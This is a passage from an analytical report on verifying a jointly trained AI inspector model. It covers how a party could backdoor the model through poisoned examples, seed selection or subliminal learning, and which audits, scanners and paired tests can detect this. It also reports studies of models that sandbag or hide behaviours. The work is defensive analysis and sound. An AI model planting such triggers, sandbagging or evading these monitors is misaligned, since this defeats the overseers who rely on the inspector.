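Suppose C's engineers contribute 200 examples that teach the inspector to clear any record containing a certain phrase. The secretariat adds them to the declared training set. All five parties then repeat the run and get identical weights, with the same backdoor in each copy. The hashes match because nobody tampered with the training. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit does not remove a model's biases. The audit does rule out undeclared data, so a suspicious party at least knows that any poison from this run is in the files it has.

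A dishonest trainer could also exploit chance by training a hundred inspectors with different random seeds, for about $40,000 at $400 a run, and proposing the one that was worst at recognising C's method. Repeating the run with the declared seed would reproduce that model perfectly. The parties could prevent this by fixing the data and settings first, then drawing the seed from a source that none of them controls.

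A training run that uses secret examples is harder to check. A may have learned through espionage how C hides its training runs, and may not want to show the others what it knows, but they can't repeat the run without seeing the examples. Scher and Thiergart discuss repeating secret work in a data centre that all sides trust not to leak it, which they call "a tall order". Zero-knowledge proofs and sealed hardware could show that the run used A's examples without revealing them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a trainer commits to its data and weights and later proves the answers to auditors' questions about them. But the other four still couldn't read A's examples to look for a planted trigger, so A might do better to keep them out of the shared inspector and use them in a model of its own.

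### The model underneath

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained base model. If that model contains a backdoor, five honest repeats of the fine-tuning can all preserve it, much as NixOS builds preserved a change in the compiled programs they started from. Liao and colleagues also take the base model as given, so their proof doesn't establish where it came from.

OPEN-1B is a base model whose pretraining anyone can check, but it is too weak to judge complicated records. It scored 25.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing would give 25%. Repeatable training is probably not the main reason for the low score, because a similar-sized model trained on ten times as much text scored only 26.9%.

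The parties could pretrain a larger base model themselves. At the speed that Rhyner and colleagues measured, training a model with 14 billion weights on 400 billion tokens would take about 27,000 GPU-hours. OPEN-1B took more than that, although it has only about a ninth as many weights. With 4 trillion tokens, each repeat would cost about $1.3 million, a small sum for a state. Nobody has shown that this speed would hold on a large cluster or through months of training. The model would also probably be well behind the best ones. And the parties couldn't read that much text to check that it was harmless. Much of it would come from the public web, where an attacker could have planted poisoned pages before anyone collected the data.

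## Whether a hidden behaviour can be found in weights

After a matching training run, the five parties still have to find out whether the declared inputs are harmless. With a program, they could read the source code, where the programming language gives each line a fixed meaning. Weights have no readable equivalent of source code. In a model with 14 billion weights, a single judgement depends on a huge number of them at once, and nobody can simply point to the ones that would make the model ignore a breach when it sees a certain phrase.

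The training data and settings determine the weights, but someone who has read all the data and settings can't predict everything the model will do. The parties therefore have to rely on the data, tests of the model's behaviour, and whatever traces they can detect in the weights.

### A few hundred documents

A team of experts could realistically read all of a model's fine-tuning data, but not its pretraining data. The fine-tuning set in the earlier cost example has 100,000 records of 4,096 tokens, or about 300 million words, which would take one reader roughly ten working years. Four trillion tokens of pretraining text would take one reader about 100,000 working years.

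An attacker may need to add very little to a model's training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens.

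The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When the team raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the total. The parties therefore can't count on clean data to dilute the 200 poisoned examples that C's engineers contributed in the earlier scenario.

Gibberish is a mild behaviour, and users would soon notice it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. This is somewhat reassuring about the base model, because an attacker who poisons public web pages would need an effect that lasts through fine-tuning for a task they may know nothing about. It is less reassuring about the fine-tuning data.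 An inspector's backdoor could be as simple as the gibberish one, because the model would only have to answer "no breach" whenever the phrase appears.

### Traits that pass through harmless data

Careful readers might find 200 examples that wrongly clear a breach, but some data can change a model even though every example looks innocent. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and re-examines it. In the basic experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on about 10,000 of the rest. The student then often answers "cats" when asked for its favourite animal.

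The original experiments found this effect when teacher and student started from the same base model. Researchers disagree about how robust it is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the adapter they trained, and vanished when they trained all the weights instead. The effect also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% when given none. Before training, it mentioned them in 9%.

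Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also found transfer between models with different starting weights, training text, sizes and designs, though usually much weaker. With number lists and the same base model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, typically 35 percentage points above their own controls. When the starting weights and the order of the training text both differed, 19% did, typically by less than one point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between two larger models from different families.

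Using a different base model therefore gives some protection, but it isn't dependable. When Tang and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of its finished text, pairs with the same base no longer had a consistent advantage.

### An old inspector as teacher

Hand-labelling 100,000 records is expensive, so the obvious shortcut is to let the current version of an inspector label the training data for the next. A backdoored version could pass on its backdoor directly by clearing a record that contains the trigger. Through subliminal learning, it might also do so when all its labels are correct and none of the records contain the trigger. The experiments above transferred preferences for animals, trees and colours, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers have transferred backdoors too. Successive versions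 would probably share a base model, the condition under which transfer through finished text is strongest.

The problem resembles Thompson's trusting-trust attack, in which a corrupted compiler corrupts its successor even though the successor's source is clean. Unlike the compiler, which copies its change exactly, a student model picks up a trait imperfectly and sometimes not at all. The defence is also less exact. The parties could train a second inspector on an unrelated model's labels for the same records, but the two inspectors would differ for many innocent reasons, so a mismatch would not prove tampering.

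It is unclear how much a simple label can carry from the old inspector to the new one. A teacher model makes many choices when it writes a list of numbers, but only one per record when it answers "breach" or "no breach". If the old inspector also wrote explanations for the new one to learn from, it would have far more choices. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text, even after filtering. The safest labels would come from breaches the parties staged themselves, because they already know the right answer.

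### What cryptography rules out

If the data can't settle the question, the parties have to examine the finished model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that no practical test can detect some backdoors. In their example, a bank hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They proved that undetectable backdoors are possible in two settings.

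| | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester can do | Send inputs and see the answers | Read all the weights and the training data |
| What the proof assumes | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. A variant assumes that a hidden pattern in noisy data is hard to find |
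| What the attacker changes | The model itself | Only the random numbers used in training |
| Whether a repeated run would expose it | Yes, since honest training gives different weights | Only if the attacker could not choose the random numbers |

In the first setting, someone who has the weights but not the key can't find any input on which the backdoored and honest models differ. They might still notice the extra part of the network that checks for the key, because the construction isn't designed to hide it.

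The second result is stronger but applies to a much narrower class of networks. These networks begin with a layer of random numbers that training never adjusts, and the attacker draws those numbers from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden pattern. For an input made of *d* numbers, he needs to change roughly *d*^ε of them to reverse the network's answer, where ε can be any fixed positive number. With 10,000 numbers and ε = 0.25, that is about ten. One weakness is that anyone who sees an altered input beside the original can work out the change and reuse it. The parties could also block this attack by drawing the random seed jointly, the same precaution that would stop a trainer from picking the most convenient of a hundred runs.

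Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the lattice result is also limited because people without the key can produce misleading inputs at least as strong as the attacker's. Their own construction works for networks with many layers, gives the attacker a large, provable advantage, and defeats testers with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, the best possible test does better than guessing by an amount that shrinks roughly as √(*m*/*n*), which is 1% for a million numbers compressed into 100. However, their key does something different, letting the attacker change an input substantially while the output stays almost the same.

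An ordinary language model doesn't fit these conditions, because training adjusts its first layer. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2024 result that covers some language models, but it relies on a form of program encryption that is far too slow to use, and even the honest models must contain such encrypted parts. So the theory shows that no general-purpose test can clear every possible network, but not that an inspector trained in the usual way could hide a backdoor from every test.

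Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a result in the other direction for an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels of its training examples. If ordinary training can teach the model to recognise the trigger from a set of labelled examples, then a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, every effective backdoor could be reconstructed.

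This would apply to an engineer who can only submit examples, but the defender needs to know which inputs set off the backdoor. Those inputs were obvious in the experiments because the models answered them with a fixed hostile sentence. A corrupted inspector would answer "no breach", as an honest one does when it finds nothing.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods for removing any backdoor a model may have without first checking for one, and compares this to washing hands without first checking for germs. In one of its examples, which is close to the inspector case, a tax authority buys a model that picks out suspicious returns, and the seller has secretly made it approve returns from a list of favoured people.

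The method builds on an older trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. To calculate 38 + 25 safely:

1. Pick a random number, such as 71.
2. Ask the program for 38 + 71, which gives 9, and for 25 − 71, which gives 54.
3. Ask it for 9 + 54, which gives 63, the right answer.
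4. Repeat with other random numbers and take the most common result.

An attacker gains nothing by corrupting the answer to 38 + 25, because the user almost never asks that question. Each round gives a wrong answer at most about 39% of the time, so the majority answer after 101 rounds is wrong at most about 1% of the time.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work when the correct answers follow, at least approximately, a linear or polynomial formula, or a simple set of yes-or-no questions such as a shallow decision tree. These methods don't need access to the weights, but the user must be able to break a question into random ones whose answers combine into the answer to the original. Nobody knows how to do that for the question "do these messages reveal a secret training run?"

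As a cruder alternative, the 2022 paper suggests adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers. This neutralises an alteration smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a larger one.

### How often auditors succeed

Researchers have also measured detection directly by giving auditors models with a planted hidden behaviour. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its makers scored it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* then described AI agents that could uncover a hidden goal without human help.

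*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test. It uses 56 versions of a model with 70 billion weights, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. An AI investigator examined each version 16 times and could submit ten guesses each time. It named the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only converse with the model. The best extra tool, which has the model continue many fragments of raw text, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internal activity did less well. On the hardest quarter of the versions, the average across all tools was 22.2%. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current model might do considerably better.

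One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles favouritism towards one party, in that the model gave only praise to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this through conversation, and none of the tools for reading internal activity helped. Once the investigator could make the model write the user's side of the conversation, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one of the four versions and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed what to test.

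All 56 models had something to find, so the benchmark is little help in estimating false alarms. A British-led exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), did include honest models. A team received five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. The other three were honest but had odd, harmless habits chosen to mislead the team. After 160 hours with access to the models' internal activity, the team correctly identified one of the two underperformers, but missed the other and wrongly flagged all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it was right about two of the five, still slightly below the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

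Five models are too few to give a reliable rate, but the parties should take the false accusations seriously. If three honest updates in a row trigger an investigation of C, the parties will probably stop trusting their auditors, or each other.

### Traces in the weights

Automatic scanners have done better, mostly on narrower problems. Microsoft's scanner tries to make a model repeat fragments of the poisoned examples it has memorised, then looks for a phrase that keeps recurring. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models with up to 14 billion weights and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. The 41 models also had a fixed malicious output, which is easier to recognise than an inspector's failure to report a problem.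 And memorised fragments don't always appear. When *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a different backdoor, only one of 512 random outputs was related to that backdoor.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found backdoor triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, then calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. These scores are nearly useless alone, because any two clean fine-tunes amplify much the same tokens. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tunes of the same base, and picks the token that stands out most. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, that token, out of roughly 50,000, was part of the trigger. In a separate test, a refined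 version of the method flagged none of six clean models.

This method is the closest so far to reviewing weights the way one reviews code, and the parties would have everything it needs if they trusted the base model. But it has serious limits. It was tested on models with well under a billion weights. An attacker who knew the method and trained against it escaped detection in all eight attempts, without making the backdoor less effective. Resetting every weight that the method examines left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so the trace in those weights reveals the trigger but is not what makes the backdoor work.

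| Test | What the auditor could use | Result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four human teams | Several auditing tools | 3 of 4 teams found the objective | No honest models |
| AI investigator | Conversation | 35.5% of attempts | No honest models |
| AI investigator with its best tool | Conversation and raw text | 58.0% of attempts | No honest models |
| Human team, first phase | Conversation and internal activity | 1 of 2 underperformers | 3 of 3 honest models |
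| Human team, second phase | The same, plus training | 2 of 5 models judged correctly | At least 2 of 3 honest models |
| Microsoft's scanner | Running the model | 36 of 41 backdoors | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Weight comparison | Weights, base model and clean fine-tunes | 14 of 14 backdoors | 0 of 6 clean models |

Larger models seem harder to examine this way. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme on hidden backdoors from 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that analysing weights works best on small models and much less well on large, complex ones. Searching for an input that triggers the backdoor was more successful but takes far more computing. The report calls completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem.

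Monitoring a model while it runs may be more promising, because nobody has to guess the trigger in advance. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models with up to 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Patterns in their internal activity distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, although some of these patterns had no control over the switch. However, the researchers knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it. The sealed hardware could run a monitor for such patterns beside the inspector and send a notice if it detected a suspicious one. In the British exercise, a different kind of monitor correctly flagged one of the underperformers but also raised false alarms over the honest models' odd habits.

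### An inspector that stays silent about one party

The five parties have one advantage over the auditors in these exercises, because they know which behaviour to look for. They can test for favouritism with pairs of records. An expert writes up a staged breach as if it had happened at A, then makes a copy that substitutes C's names, sites, project titles and language. Both records describe the same breach, so an inspector that favours neither party should give them nearly the same score. The parties average the difference in scores, *s*(*x*_A) − *s*(*x*_C), over many pairs.

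Such a test can detect a small general bias. Suppose the inspector scores C's copies 0.03 lower on average, which is enough to turn a score of 0.82 into 0.79 and stop a notice at a threshold of 0.8. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.1 across pairs, about 90 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual significance level. The parties could easily stage that many. They should write the pairs after the weights are final, so that nobody can train the inspector to pass them.

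A gap would not prove that C had cheated. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts from honest data. An inspector might score C's records lower because its training data included few examples in C's language. The parties would want to fix that too, but they should not treat it as an attack.

Paired tests are much weaker against a trigger that has nothing to do with C's identity. If the inspector clears any record containing a particular phrase, and the phrase appears in neither copy, both copies get the same high score. If testers found no suspicious gap in 3,000 pairs, they could be 95% confident that such gaps occur in fewer than one in 1,000 pairs of that kind. But C chooses what goes into its records and can include the phrase whenever it needs to. Testing every phrase is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows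 about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences, which would take about 200,000 years to test at a million per second.

A better test would run the inspector on C's real records. C would first commit to the hashes of all its files. The sealed hardware would then insert a staged breach at a random place, run the inspector, and check that it would have sent a notice, without showing the files to anyone. If C had spread the phrase throughout its records to be safe, the inspector would fail to report the staged breach, which would expose the backdoor. But the test would probably miss the backdoor if C had put the phrase only in the files about its secret training run. A second inspector, built from a different base model and with different labels, would have a better chance of reporting those files, because C would have had to plant a backdoor in that one too.
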